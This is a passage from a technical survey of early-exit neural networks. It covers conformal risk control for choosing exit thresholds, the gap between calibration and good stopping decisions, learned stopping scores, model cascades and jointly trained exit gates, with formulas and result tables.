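3. With 99 recorded scores and a tolerance of 5%, use the 95th lowest as the threshold.

If any exits disagree with the full model on a new input, there is a 95% chance that all of them score no higher than the threshold. The network stops early only when a score is above the threshold, so in those cases it returns the full model's answer. Habib and Shihab's nested prediction sets also calibrate on one worst score per input. The alternative is to calibrate each exit separately and divide the 5% error allowance among the exits.

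The table shows how many of the 24 layers ran on average, with a target of 95% agreement. The first two methods have no guarantee. One exits at the same layer for every input, and the other exits when the temperature-scaled confidence reaches 0.95.

| Task | Same layer for all | Confidence of 0.95 | Separate thresholds | Shared threshold | Agreement, shared threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 18.4 | 16.6 | 15.7 | 10.8 | 97.2% |
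| Fact verification | 21.0 | 20.1 | 19.6 | 16.8 | 96.9% |
| News topics | 22.0 | 22.3 | 20.6 | 10.2 | 97.1% |
| Sentence similarity | 24.0 | – | 23.6 | 17.6 | 96.4% |

The shared threshold saves the most on every task. Agreement still exceeds the target, partly because many inputs have no disagreeing exits and partly because a high score at a disagreeing exit has no effect if the network has already stopped at one that agrees. The last task is regression, where two answers count as agreeing if they differ by at most half a point on the five-point scale. The learned score works there even though the heads output no probabilities.

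Running fewer layers does not always save time, because the exit heads and their extra networks also take time to run. A layer took 0.85 milliseconds, while a head and its extra network together took 0.31 milliseconds. With a tolerance of 10% and no parallel processing, the early-exit model needed 51% of the full model's time on news topics but 98% on sentence similarity.

### Limits on a whole generated text

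A generative model makes a separate exit decision for every token, but users care about the whole text. *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*, or CALM, therefore chooses a threshold for single tokens that limits the loss over complete outputs. The loss is either the difference from the full model's output or the drop in quality relative to a human reference. The guarantee holds with 95% probability.

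The experiments used a T5 model with eight decoder layers, the ones that write the output. An ideal rule that stopped at the first layer to agree with the last would have needed only 1.5 layers per token when summarising news articles, with almost no loss of quality. CALM tried three practical scores in place of this rule:

- the gap between the two largest token probabilities
- the similarity between the vectors at neighbouring layers, which is high once the vector has stopped changing
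- a linear classifier trained to predict agreement with the last layer

Mistakes near the start of a text do more damage, because more tokens depend on them. The threshold therefore falls as the text gets longer:

threshold at token t = 0.9λ + 0.1 · exp(−τt/N)

Here N is the maximum length and τ sets how fast the threshold falls. With λ = 0.8 and τ = 4, the threshold drops from 0.82 at the first token to 0.72 at the last.

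To choose λ, CALM tests candidate values from the highest down. For each one it calculates a p-value, an upper limit on the chance of measuring such a low loss if the candidate were in fact unsafe. In its simplest form, with n held-out texts, a limit δ and a measured loss L̂ below that limit, this is

p = exp(−2n(δ − L̂)²)

With 1,000 texts and a limit of 10%, a measured loss of 5% gives p = 0.007, and the candidate passes. A measured loss of 7% gives p = 0.17, so the search stops and returns the previous candidate. Testing many candidates normally requires a stricter level for each test. Testing them in a fixed order avoids this, because the search can return an unsafe value only if the first unsafe candidate it tests passes by luck, and the probability of that is at most 5%. The experiments used a tighter formula for p but the same procedure.

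The table gives results for the top-two gap on summarisation and on questions about Wikipedia passages.

| Limit on the loss | Summaries, layers | Summaries, speedup | Questions, layers | Questions, speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 difference from the full model's text | 5.73 | 1.41 | 1.65 | 1.63 |
| 0.25 difference from the full model's text | 2.62 | 2.57 | 1.03 | 1.88 |
| 0.02 drop in quality | 3.75 | 1.96 | 1.65 | 1.63 |
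| 0.05 drop in quality | 1.73 | 3.53 | 1.65 | 1.63 |

Limiting the drop in quality allows far earlier exits on summaries, since two summaries can differ in wording and be equally good. The speedups on question answering are modest because early exits speed up only the generation of answers, which average just five tokens. Even the full model takes little longer to generate them than to process the passage.

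The top-two gap needed the fewest layers in nearly every test, but computing it requires scoring the whole vocabulary at each exit. Under the strictest limit on summaries, this more than doubled the decoder's total operations. The method still saved time because the check can run alongside the next layer. The linear classifier used 7.16 layers in the same test and was just as fast.

### Two rules for choosing the threshold

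Jazbec, Timans and colleagues (2024), in *Fast yet Safe*, extended risk control to image networks and made it less cautious. They define the loss of a threshold λ as the difference between two losses on the same input:

R(λ) = average of [ loss of the early-exit output − loss of the full model's output ]

Both losses use the true label if the developer has one, and otherwise the full model's prediction. With true labels, the difference can be negative on a single input, because an early exit is sometimes right where the last exit is wrong.

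For a guarantee on average, the network uses the lowest threshold that satisfies

n/(n + 1) · R̂(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ ε

Here R̂ is the loss measured on n held-out inputs, B is the largest possible loss and ε is the limit. The formula treats the new input as one more example with the worst possible loss. With 100 held-out images, a largest loss of 1 and a limit of 5%, the measured loss can be at most (101 × 0.05 − 1)/100 = 4.05%. Stopping early can therefore add a net total of at most four errors on the 100 images. With 1,000 images, the measured loss can be up to 4.9%.

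To get a guarantee that holds with high probability, Jazbec and colleagues replace the measured loss with an upper confidence bound, a value that the true loss has at most a 10% chance of exceeding. The network uses the lowest threshold above which this bound stays under the limit.

The bound comes from a betting game, like the confidence sequences for prediction sets. To test whether the true loss could be as high as r, a gambler starts with one dollar and multiplies it after each held-out example by

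1 − ν(L − r)

L is the loss on that example, and ν is the size of the bet, which can be at most 1 when the largest loss is 1. If the true loss were r or more, the game would be fair or unfavourable, and the chance of ever reaching ten dollars would be at most 10%. A gambler who reaches ten dollars can therefore rule out r.

Suppose stopping early changes nothing on any held-out image, so every L is zero. For r = 0.05, the money grows by at most 5% per image, and it takes at least 48 images to reach ten dollars. For r = 0.01, it takes at least 232, so 100 images are too few to establish a limit of 1% even in this best case.

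### Why this saves more than CALM's test

The formula for p in CALM works only for losses between 0 and 1, so the method counts every negative loss as zero. Suppose stopping early makes six of 100 answers worse and three better. The net loss is 3%, but CALM's test uses 6%, so the method sets a higher threshold than it needs to meet the limit. The betting game accepts negative losses and adjusts the size of its bets to how much the losses vary.

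Jazbec and colleagues repeated the summarisation and question-answering experiments with a larger T5 and with 100 or 1,000 held-out texts instead of the original 8,000 or so. The upper confidence bound allowed earlier exits than CALM's test in every case, and the advantage was largest with 100 texts. The rule whose guarantee holds on average allowed the earliest exits.

### The assumption behind the rules

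Jazbec and colleagues assume marginal monotonicity, meaning that later exits are better on average over all inputs, and conclude that the average loss falls whenever the threshold rises. This does not always follow, because raising the threshold changes the exit for only some inputs. Suppose the last exit is better over all images, but among those with a first-exit confidence between 0.7 and 0.8, the first exit is right on 90% and the last on only 80%. Raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 sends these images to the last exit and makes the network less accurate. A developer can detect this by plotting the loss against the threshold on held-out data, but not from the accuracy of each exit alone.

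The rule for a guarantee on average comes from *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), which proves it only for losses that never rise with the threshold on any single input, and shows that it can fail badly otherwise. Overthinking networks violate this condition, which leaves a further gap in the guarantee. Jazbec and colleagues argue that a falling average loss is enough, but *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) analyses a counterexample to this claim.

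In one version of the counterexample, 100 candidate thresholds each have a true loss of 10% and one final threshold has no loss, so the average loss never rises. The losses at different thresholds are independent. With 100 held-out inputs and a limit of 5%, each unsafe threshold has about a 2.4% chance of looking safe. The chance that at least one of them looks safe is about 91%, so the expected loss is 9.1%.

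Real networks are unlikely to come close to this case. Neighbouring thresholds send most inputs to the same exits, so they offer far fewer independent chances of a lucky result. The average test loss stayed within the limit in all the ImageNet experiments in *Fast yet Safe*. Aldirawi and colleagues also bound the excess over the chosen limit. For losses between 0 and 1 and 100 candidate thresholds, the excess is at most 5.6 points with 1,000 held-out inputs and 1.8 points with 10,000. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) gives a guarantee that depends on stability, meaning how much the loss changes when one example is added to or removed from the held-out set.

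The upper confidence bound does not have this weakness. For a fixed list of candidates, the rule picks an unsafe threshold only if the bound is too low at a single threshold, the highest unsafe one. The chance of that is at most 10%.

### Savings on images

The ImageNet tests covered MSDNet, MSDNet with L2W-DEN's weighted training, the Dynamic Vision Transformer and Dynamic Perceiver. The table shows the mean reduction in the average exit layer across the four networks. "Average" and "90%" stand for the two kinds of guarantee, and the number is the size of the held-out set.

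| What the limit applies to | Limit | Average, 100 | 90%, 100 | Average, 1,000 | 90%, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers, against true labels | 5% | 61% | 46% | 64% | 60% |
| Answers, against the full model | 5% | 51% | 38% | 52% | 50% |
| All probabilities, against true labels | 5% | 51% | 34% | 56% | 52% |
| Answers, against true labels | 1% | 47% | 0% | 50% | 38% |
| All probabilities, against true labels | 1% | 15% | 0% | 40% | 35% |

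With a 5% limit on the answers, the stronger guarantee reduced savings by 15 points with 100 images and by 4 points with 1,000. With a 1% limit and 100 images, it allowed no early exits in any of the networks, as the betting example would suggest.

The rows for "all probabilities" matter to anyone who reads the confidences, because an early exit can return the right label and still report a much worse probability for it. To prevent this, Jazbec and colleagues limit the increase in the Brier score, summed over all classes. The ECE is unsuitable because it is not defined for a single input, and log loss is unsuitable because it has no maximum. Savings are smaller under the Brier limit. A 5% limit here allows an increase of 0.05 in a score that runs from 0 to 2, which is not equivalent to losing five points of accuracy.

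The same pattern appears in semantic segmentation, where a network labels every pixel of a street scene. Under the high-probability rule and a limit of 5%, the network ran 34% to 36% fewer layers when the limit applied to the labels and 14% to 19% fewer when it applied to the probabilities. These ranges cover three scores (the largest probability, the top-two gap and the entropy), each combined over the image in two ways, so the choice of score made little difference. With a limit of 1% on the probabilities, no image could exit early.

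### Aiming for an accuracy instead

Limits of this kind control how much early exits lose relative to the full model. Performance Control Early Exiting (PCEE), a lookup method from Mofakhami and colleagues, instead sets an absolute accuracy target. It stops at an exit if held-out predictions made there with similar confidence were right often enough to meet the target.

Agreement with the full model is not always the best aim. On CIFAR-100, a small MSDNet that stopped as soon as an exit matched the last one would have reached 71.64% accuracy. The smoothed lookup, with a target of 71%, reached 71.81% while using about half the layers. It kept some correct early answers that the last exit would have got wrong. Mofakhami and colleagues also found that a large MSDNet with the lookup was more accurate than a small one that ran to the end and used at least as much computation. The large model reached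 73.1% on CIFAR-100 and 72.1% on ImageNet, compared with 71.2% and 70.7% for the small one.

Accuracy usually ends up above the target, because each confidence group has to reach the target separately and some groups do much better. But PCEE doesn't account for chance error in the measured accuracies, so its target is not a guarantee in the sense of risk control. The CIFAR-100 tests held out 5,000 images and sorted them into 50 groups at each exit, an average of 100 per group. If a group's true accuracy is 73%, the accuracy measured on 100 images will typically be off by about 4 points, and by more in smaller groups. A developer who needs a guarantee could use the looked-up accuracy as the score and choose the threshold by one of the rules above, since those work with any score.

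### Limiting the harm from a bad prompt

Wynn and colleagues use risk control mainly for safety. Their language models receive a context from the user, such as worked examples or a document, which may be misleading. The model answers at the first layer whose confidence reaches the threshold. If no layer reaches it, the model discards the context and answers the bare question with all its layers. The loss compares these answers with those of the same model when it never sees a context:

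loss = error with context and early exits − error without context

The loss is positive when the context did harm and negative when it helped. Because this loss does not fall steadily as the threshold rises, Wynn and colleagues use the same kind of test as CALM. They keep the negative values by rescaling the losses and the limit so that −1 becomes 0, 0 becomes 0.5, and 1 stays at 1. A limit of 0.05 therefore becomes 0.525, and a threshold that meets the rescaled limit also meets the original one.

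The experiments covered eight classification tasks with four Llama models, and question answering with T5. The average loss stayed within the limit throughout. At a limit of 5%, the classification models ran 53% fewer layers on average than with negative losses set to zero. In question answering, the model fell back on answering from the question alone for 3.0% of the misleading passages and 0.9% of the helpful ones. When it did so for a misleading passage, the fallback answer was better than the early-exit answer 71% of the time.

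The limit applies to helpful and harmful contexts together, so gains on one can offset losses on the other. If half the contexts raise accuracy by 10 points and the other half lower it by 16, the average loss is 3 points, which satisfies a limit of 5%. Setting negative losses to zero would prevent this, but exits would come later. Wynn and colleagues acknowledge that the method gives no strong protection for particular worst-case prompts. They also had to forbid exits in the first half of the layers, which often gave wrong answers with high confidence.

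### An average over matching inputs

Averaging hides losses in ordinary early-exit networks too. If a tenth of the inputs belong to a rare group, exiting early can lose half of that group's correct answers and still meet a 5% limit on average loss, provided it loses none elsewhere.

A guarantee for every input is possible, but only under impractical conditions. Püttschneider and colleagues start from a known limit on the total log loss over a set of labelled examples. If the total is at most 3, every true label has a probability of at least e⁻³, or about 5%. A misclassified example must then have an entropy of at least 0.198, so any example with a lower entropy is certain to be classified correctly. With 1,000 examples and an average loss of 0.1, however, the total is 100, and the entropy would have to be practically zero to guarantee a correct prediction. The guarantee also covers only examples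 whose total loss is known, which excludes new inputs.

Risk control covers new inputs as long as they come from the same source as the held-out data. A threshold chosen on daytime photographs has no guarantee on night-time ones. Mofakhami and colleagues suggest updating the held-out accuracies with fresh data, which requires new labels. Bajpai and Hanawal adjust their threshold without labels as inputs arrive, but they replace the true risk with a learned reliability score, so the limit on the actual loss is no longer guaranteed.

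Most of these methods also use one threshold for all exits. Separate thresholds might save more computation, but there are many combinations to search. Mofakhami and colleagues calculate that trying ten values at each of eight exits gives 100 million combinations. *SAFE-KD* (2026) avoids this search by calibrating each exit of an image network separately, so that the error rate among the images each exit accepts stays below a limit. The selection effect still applies, so these separate guarantees do not guarantee a limit for the whole network. The error rate among accepted images can also rise as the threshold rises, for instance when the next images excluded were all classified correctly. Angelopoulos shows that such a limit needs a correction for instability.

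*Conformal Thinking* (2026) applies risk control to a model's written reasoning and uses two thresholds. The reasoning stops when confidence rises above the upper threshold or falls below the lower one. The lower threshold is for problems that the model is unlikely to solve however long it continues, which are similar to the futile inputs that Kubaty and colleagues describe.

Finally, a limit set relative to the full model does not correct that model's own mistakes. If the full model is right on 75% of images, a 5% limit on lost accuracy guarantees only about 70%. The practical advantage of a relative limit is that a developer can always meet it by running every layer, whereas no threshold can guarantee an absolute accuracy of 90% if none of the exits comes close to it.

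## Does better calibration make the network stop at the right exit?

An early-exit network stops when its confidence passes a threshold, so much of the work on calibrating exits assumes that more accurate confidences lead to better stopping. Mofakhami and colleagues expected temperature scaling to make an early-exit network more accurate because it improves calibration, and accuracy did rise in their tests with MSDNet on CIFAR-100. Meronen and colleagues found that their treated networks stopped at slightly better exits, although the treatment also included averaging over the exits.

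*Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (Kubaty et al., 2026) argues that better calibration doesn't necessarily make a network stop at the right exit, because an exit can be perfectly calibrated and still give no indication of whether a later exit would do better.

### What calibration leaves open

Their argument starts with an extreme case in which every exit gives each label its true probability for the input. If 70% of images just like a blurred photograph show a cat, every exit would give "cat" a probability of 70%. All the exits would then agree on every input, so the network could always stop at the first one, and the remaining layers would be useless.

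Real exits can only meet a weaker standard. An exit divides the inputs into groups that receive the same probabilities, and it is calibrated if those probabilities match how often each label occurs in the group. The groups can be so coarse that an exit that ignores the image and gives every class its overall frequency is perfectly calibrated, with all the inputs in one group. Calibration also doesn't constrain how the groups at one exit relate to those at the next, so a later calibrated exit may be better or worse than an earlier one.

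Extra layers are useful if they divide the inputs more finely. A later exit refines an earlier one if it splits the earlier exit's groups and never merges inputs from different groups. Suppose photographs of type A always show a cat, photographs of type B show one 20% of the time, and the two types are equally common. An exit that can't separate the types gives "cat" a probability of 60% for both and is right 60% of the time. A deeper exit that separates them gives "cat" 100% for A and 20% for B, and is right 90% of the time. Both exits have an ECE of zero. If they were swapped, both ECEs would still be zero, but accuracy would fall by 30 points from the earlier exit to the later one.

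*Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel et al., 2025) draws a similar distinction for decisions in general. It divides the loss from bad decisions into a part that recalibration can remove and a "grouping loss", which comes from differences between inputs that receive the same confidence. When the grouping loss dominates, the classifier needs further training. In the example, all of the weaker exit's avoidable loss is grouping loss.

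Kubaty and colleagues don't offer a way to train exits so that each one refines the one before. They also consider it nearly impossible to measure how finely an exit divides inputs as complex as photographs. Their theory explains why calibration is not enough, but developers need some other measure to compare real exits.

### The order of the confidences

The usual thresholds for budgeted batch classification depend only on how the images rank by confidence, so changing the confidences without changing their order should make no difference. Kubaty, Szatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction Is a Better Performance Proxy for Early-Exit Networks Than Calibration*, an earlier version of the work, tested this on MSDNet. They replaced each confidence c with

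ĉ = 1/C + (1 − 1/C) · ((c − 1/C) / (1 − 1/C))^α

Here C is the number of classes. Setting α to 10 lowers the confidences and setting it to 0.1 raises them, but neither changes their order. The transformation also mixes in 5% of the original confidence to keep nearby values distinct. With 100 classes, a confidence of 0.8 becomes about 0.15 when α is 10 and about 0.97 when α is 0.1. The ECE rose sharply in both cases, yet accuracy at each budget stayed almost the same.

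Temperature scaling can change how images rank by confidence. Suppose one image has logits of 3, 2.9 and −10, and another has 1.2, 0.2 and 0.2. Raising the temperature from 1 to 3 lowers the first image's confidence from 0.52 to 0.50 and the second's from 0.58 to 0.41, so the first image ends up with the higher confidence. Only one other class has a logit close to the top one in the first image, so its confidence stays near one half, while the second image's moves towards one third.

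The order can even improve when calibration gets worse. Kubaty and colleagues calibrated an MSDNet on CIFAR-100, then multiplied the temperature at every exit by 0.3 to make the network overconfident, or by 3 to make it underconfident. The overconfident network was more accurate than the calibrated one for the same computation, despite a much higher ECE. Overconfidence also slightly helped networks with the Laplace approximation, with or without averaging over exits.

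One possible reason is that a low temperature makes the order depend mainly on the gap between the two largest logits, because the other classes then receive almost no probability. Kubaty and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### A label for the right time to stop

To judge a stopping score directly, Kubaty and colleagues define an ideal stopping label for every input at every exit. The label is 1 if the exit is right, or if it and all later exits are wrong. It is 0 if the exit is wrong but a later one is right. The table shows these labels for three inputs in a network with four exits.

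| Input | Answers at exits 1 to 4 | Stopping labels |
|---|---|---|
| Needs more layers | wrong, wrong, right, right | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| Hopeless | wrong, wrong, wrong, wrong | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Overthinking | right, wrong, right, wrong | 1, 0, 1, 1 |

The label at the last exit is always 1 because the network can't continue. On the overthinking input, the network should stop at exit 1. If it doesn't, it should continue past exit 2 and stop at exit 3, before the answer becomes wrong again.

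The label differs most from a calibrated confidence on the "futile" inputs described earlier, where the label is 1 at every exit but the confidence stays low.

For the theory, Kubaty and colleagues write the probability that the label at exit m is 1 as

P(stop at m) = P(exit m is right) + Πₑ P(exit e is wrong), with e running from m to M

The product treats the exits' errors as independent, which is unrealistic for heads that share a backbone. If three exits remain and each has a 50% chance of being wrong, the formula gives 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625. But if all three return the same answer, they are right or wrong together, so the correct value is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The formula can greatly underestimate how often the network should stop.

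This weakness has little effect on the rest of the work. Kubaty and colleagues use the formula to show that, on average, stopping becomes more appropriate with depth if the exits are calibrated and each refines the one before. The argument also works without independence, because the chance that all exits after m are wrong is never smaller than the chance that exit m and all exits after it are wrong. Their practical method learns from observed labels and does not use the product.

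### Learning and measuring a stopping score

The practical method adds a small network to each exit to predict the stopping label. This network has two layers, with 128 hidden units, and takes the five largest probabilities from the current exit and from each earlier one, so the tenth exit uses 50 numbers. Kubaty and colleagues train it on the same held-out images they use for temperature scaling. They compare its output, instead of the largest class probability, with the exit threshold. They leave the backbone and heads unchanged, so each exit's answers stay the same.

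The small network at the tenth exit needs about 6,500 multiplications. In a ResNet-34, the small networks at all exits together added about 0.001% to the total computation.

Kubaty and colleagues also use the label to define the early-exit failure prediction (EEFP) score, which is the AUROC of a stopping score against the label. This is the chance that an input where the network should stop receives a higher stopping score than one where it should continue.

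Ordinary failure prediction instead asks whether right answers receive higher confidence than wrong ones. Suppose an exit gives these confidences to four inputs:

| Input | Confidence | Stopping label |
|---|---|---|
| The exit is right | 0.9 | 1 |
| The exit is wrong, but a later one is right | 0.6 | 0 |
| The exit is wrong, but a later one is right | 0.4 | 0 |
| This exit and all later ones are wrong | 0.3 | 1 |

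The ordinary AUROC is 1, because the only right answer has the highest confidence. The EEFP score is 0.5, because only two of the four pairs that combine a label of 1 with a label of 0 are in the correct order, namely the two that include the right answer. Raising the hopeless input's score from 0.3 to 0.7 would increase the EEFP score to 1, although 0.7 would badly overestimate the chance that the answer is right.

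### Results on image networks

The table compares the learned score with ordinary confidence, before and after temperature scaling. The accuracy rows show results at 25%, 50% and 75% of the full computation. The ECE and EEFP rows show averages over the exits.

| Network and data | Measure | Untreated | Calibrated | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSDNet, CIFAR-100 | Accuracy at 25% | 71.38 | 71.92 | 73.27 |
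| | Accuracy at 50% | 75.01 | 75.30 | 75.66 |
| | Accuracy at 75% | 75.48 | 75.46 | 75.58 |
| | ECE | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| | EEFP | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | Accuracy at 25% | 48.20 | 48.91 | 50.67 |
| | Accuracy at 50% | 62.44 | 62.98 | 64.06 |
| | Accuracy at 75% | 65.66 | 65.73 | 67.03 |
| | ECE | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.26 |
| | EEFP | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| EfficientNet-B2, ImageNet | Accuracy at 25% | 33.99 | 33.70 | 34.50 |
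| | Accuracy at 50% | 62.16 | 62.99 | 63.46 |
| | Accuracy at 75% | 76.88 | 77.49 | 77.57 |
| | ECE | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| | EEFP | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Vision transformer (ViT-S), ImageNet | Accuracy at 25% | 39.67 | 39.40 | 40.18 |
| | Accuracy at 50% | 71.03 | 72.04 | 72.45 |
| | Accuracy at 75% | 80.19 | 80.34 | 80.41 |
| | ECE | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| | EEFP | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.84 |

The learned score gives the highest accuracy in all twelve comparisons, even though it is much worse calibrated than the temperature-scaled confidence. On CIFAR-100, at a quarter of the computation, it adds 1.35 points to the calibrated network's accuracy. In three of the four networks, the advantage nearly disappears at 75% of the computation.

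Calibration also raised accuracy in nine of the twelve comparisons, by up to one point for the vision transformer at half the computation. These results contradict the idea that good calibration is enough to make a network stop at the right exit, but they don't show that calibrating an untreated network usually harms its stopping decisions.

EEFP follows accuracy better than ECE, though not perfectly. In EfficientNet-B2, the calibrated and learned scores have the same EEFP to two decimal places, but the network is 0.8 points more accurate with the learned score at a quarter of the computation. EEFP averages over every possible threshold and includes images that would already have left at an earlier exit. Kubaty and colleagues also tried a version that uses the actual thresholds and counts only the images that reach each exit. Like the original, it gave the deliberately overconfident MSDNet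 a better score than the calibrated one, but by a smaller margin.

The learned score might have done better simply because a small network is more flexible than a temperature. To check, Kubaty and colleagues used the same small network as a calibration method by training it to predict whether the current exit was right. The table shows the results for the ResNet-34.

| Stopping score | 25% | 50% | 75% | ECE |
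|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 48.91 | 62.98 | 65.73 | 0.02 |
| Small network, trained on correctness | 49.12 | 63.49 | 66.58 | 0.01 |
| Small network, trained on the stopping label | 50.67 | 64.06 | 67.03 | 0.26 |

The new stopping label accounts for almost 90% of the gain over temperature scaling at a quarter of the computation, but at three quarters, about two thirds of the gain comes from the small network itself. The label therefore matters most when computation is limited, which would make sense if much of its benefit comes from stopping early on images that no exit would classify correctly.

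The small network needs more than the largest probability from each exit. With only that input, accuracy at a quarter of the computation was 48.81%, about the same as with temperature scaling. Using all 200 class probabilities was slightly worse than using five, possibly because the very small ones add noise. Including the earlier exits' predictions raised accuracy from 66.2% to 67.0% at three quarters of the computation but made almost no difference at a quarter.

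The learned score also improved networks trained with gradient equilibrium, Zero Time Waste or distillation. At a quarter of the computation, it beat temperature scaling by 1.2 to 1.7 points for each of the three methods.

### What cascades add

A cascade runs separate models of increasing size until one of them gives an acceptable answer. It raises the same question about when to stop, though its models share no layers. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, derive the best possible rule for two models. The cascade should run the large model on an input x if

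P(large model is right | x) − P(small model is right | x) > c

The constant c is the smallest gain in accuracy that justifies running the large model. Suppose c is 0.1. If the small model has a 50% chance of being right and the large one 90%, the large model is worth running. If the chances are 20% and 25%, it isn't, even though the small model should be less confident than in the first case.

A confidence threshold can match the best rule if the large model helps more on inputs the small model is less likely to get right. This happens, for instance, when the large model is equally accurate on all inputs. In an ordinary ImageNet cascade, Jitkrittum and colleagues found little benefit from using anything beyond the small model's confidence.

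They then constructed cases where confidence fails. In one, the large model trained on all the dog images in ImageNet but only a few percent of the others. A confidence threshold sent it difficult non-dog images, on which it did worse than the small model. In another, the training images in 10 or 25 of the 100 CIFAR-100 classes had random labels. The small model had low confidence on these classes, so the cascade often ran the large model, which did no better. Images from these classes resemble the hopeless inputs in a multi-exit network.

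In both cases, a learned rule did better. It used a small network that received only the small model's class probabilities and estimated how much the large model would help. One version was trained to predict +1 when only the large model was right, −1 when only the small model was right, and 0 otherwise. When the dog specialist trained on 8% of the other images, this version overfit, doing well on its own training data but failing on new images, even though its hidden layers had only 64 and 16 units.

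This target also exposes a weakness in the ideal stopping label. In a network with two exits, the label at the first exit is 0 if only the second exit is right, and 1 in all other cases. An input where only the first exit is right therefore gets the same label as one where both are right. Suppose the second exit has a 20% chance of correcting a wrong answer on each of two inputs, and a 15% chance of spoiling a right answer on one of them. Continuing would raise expected accuracy by 20 points on one input and only 5 points on the other, but a perfect predictor of the stopping label would give both a score of 0.8. Networks that overthink might therefore benefit from the target with three values, but Kubaty and colleagues compared their label only with plain correctness.

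Kubaty and colleagues' small network may be less useful in cascades. They point out that each model can be many times larger than the one before, so predicting whether the next model will fail may require a powerful model.

### Where calibration does help

Calibration has a clearer benefit when the stopping rule compares confidences from different models. In *When Models Know When They Do Not Know*, Hao, Lu and colleagues (2026) combined Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters in a cascade. They grouped held-out questions by the small model's confidence and calculated the large model's average confidence minus the small model's for each group. The cascade kept the small model's answer for new questions in the groups where this difference was smallest.

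Suppose the small model reports 90% confidence on a group of questions but gets only 60% of them right, while the large model reports 80% confidence and gets 80% right. The small model's confidence is 10 points higher, although its accuracy is 20 points lower. Calibration corrects this comparison even if it doesn't change how each model ranks the questions by confidence.

On five sets of programming, mathematics, science and general knowledge questions, calibrated confidences gave higher accuracy than raw ones when the small model answered the same share of questions. On ImageNet, calibration made almost no difference, which Hao and colleagues attribute to the small image model already being well calibrated. The method of calibration mattered little. On school mathematics problems, the cascade recovered 75% to 76% of the accuracy gap between the two models with each of three methods, averaged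 over all budgets, whereas choosing between the models at random would recover 50%.

Hao and colleagues write that their calibration methods do not change how inputs rank by confidence. That is correct for the method they describe for language models, which fits a single curve from a score to a probability. But temperature scaling can change the ranking when there are three or more classes, as the earlier example with two images showed.

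The same reasoning helps explain why calibration improved results for Mofakhami and colleagues. They used one threshold for all exits, so a confidence of 0.8 had to mean the same thing at every exit. Kubaty and colleagues set a separate threshold at each exit, which removes the need for a common scale. Comparing accuracy at the same threshold can also be misleading, because lower confidence keeps images in the network longer. Higher accuracy may come from using more layers rather than from choosing better exits.

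### Training the gates with the exits

A developer can also replace the threshold with a gate, a small trained module that determines whether the network stops. In *Jointly-Learned Exit and Inference for a Dynamic Neural Network*, Regol, Chataoui and Coates (2023) train the gates and heads together while keeping the backbone fixed. Their method, JEI-DNN, reduces the mismatch between training each head on all inputs and using it on only some.

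JEI-DNN first trains all the heads on all the data, then alternates between two steps:

1. For each input, it adds every exit's log loss to λ times the computation needed to reach that exit, and finds the exit with the lowest total. Gates before that exit learn to continue, and the gate there and all later gates learn to stop.
2. It trains the heads again, weighting each input's loss at an exit by the probability that the input will leave there.

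Suppose three exits have log losses of 1.2, 0.5 and 0.3 on an input, and use one third, two thirds and all of the computation. The input should leave at the exit with the lowest total of log loss plus λ times the fraction of computation used. With λ = 1, the totals are 1.53, 1.17 and 1.30, so it should leave at exit 2. With λ = 0.1, they are 1.23, 0.57 and 0.40, so it should leave at exit 3.

Unlike the ideal stopping label, this target penalizes every extra layer, even when a later exit would correct the answer. It also tends to stop inputs early when every exit gets them wrong, if their losses are similar at every exit. For an overthinking input whose best exit is the first, all the later gates learn to stop, including those at exits that give the wrong answer.

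Each gate uses four numbers from the current exit: the largest probability, the gap between the top two, the entropy, and the entropy after sharpening the probabilities. In a 14-layer vision transformer, the gates and heads added 1.12% to the full computation.

At most computation levels on CIFAR-100, JEI-DNN was more accurate than two earlier training methods that use confidence thresholds, including L2W-DEN. Most images stopped at exits 6 to 8. Very few stopped at the first four exits, which were too inaccurate, or the last four, which added little accuracy for their computation. The heads were about as accurate over all the images as those from the other methods, so the gain came from sending images to more suitable exits.

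The gates alone do not explain the improvement. When Regol and colleagues trained gates for fixed heads on CIFAR-10, the results were only slightly better than with ordinary thresholds, and less stable. Kubaty and colleagues obtained clearer gains with fixed heads, but they used different networks, a different target, and predictions from all the exits so far, so the reason for the difference is uncertain.

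JEI-DNN's probabilities were also better calibrated than those of the other methods, even after temperature scaling was applied to those methods. Regol and colleagues attribute this to the gates avoiding the early exits, which had the worst calibration in these transformers, and to confidence thresholds favouring answers whose confidence happens to be too high. Here better stopping improved the calibration of the returned answers, the reverse of the usual assumption.

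The main drawback is that each value of λ gives a single balance between accuracy and computation. A developer who wants another balance has to retrain the network or tune the gates by trial and error, whereas ordinary thresholds can be adjusted at any time.

In *Is the acquisition worth the cost?*, Regol, Cotnareanu and colleagues (2025) study how to train two classifiers jointly when the second has access to additional information. Their loss adds 1 for each wrong answer and c for each use of the second classifier. This loss is difficult to train on directly because it changes in jumps, so they derive a smoother substitute. They prove that a classifier approaching the lowest possible value of the substitute also approaches the lowest possible value of the original loss.

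### Keeping the stopping score separate from the confidence

A learned stopping score can mislead a user who reads it as confidence. Suppose an exit has a 10% chance of being right about an image, and there is an 85% chance that this exit and all later ones are wrong. The ideal stopping score is the sum of these, 95%, but the user should see a confidence of 10%. The learned score's ECE of 0.15 on CIFAR-100 reflects this difference in purpose as well as any errors in the score.

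With almost no extra computation, the network can compare the learned score with the exit threshold and report the temperature-scaled probability of the answer it returns. The developer should check that probability on held-out images that leave at the same exit, because the new stopping rule changes which images leave there. The methods for setting guaranteed thresholds work with any score, including the learned one.

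Using both numbers also separates cases that a single confidence would mix up. If both are low, the current answer is probably wrong, but more layers may correct it. If the confidence is low but the stopping score is high, more layers are unlikely to help, and the input may need to go to a person or a different model.

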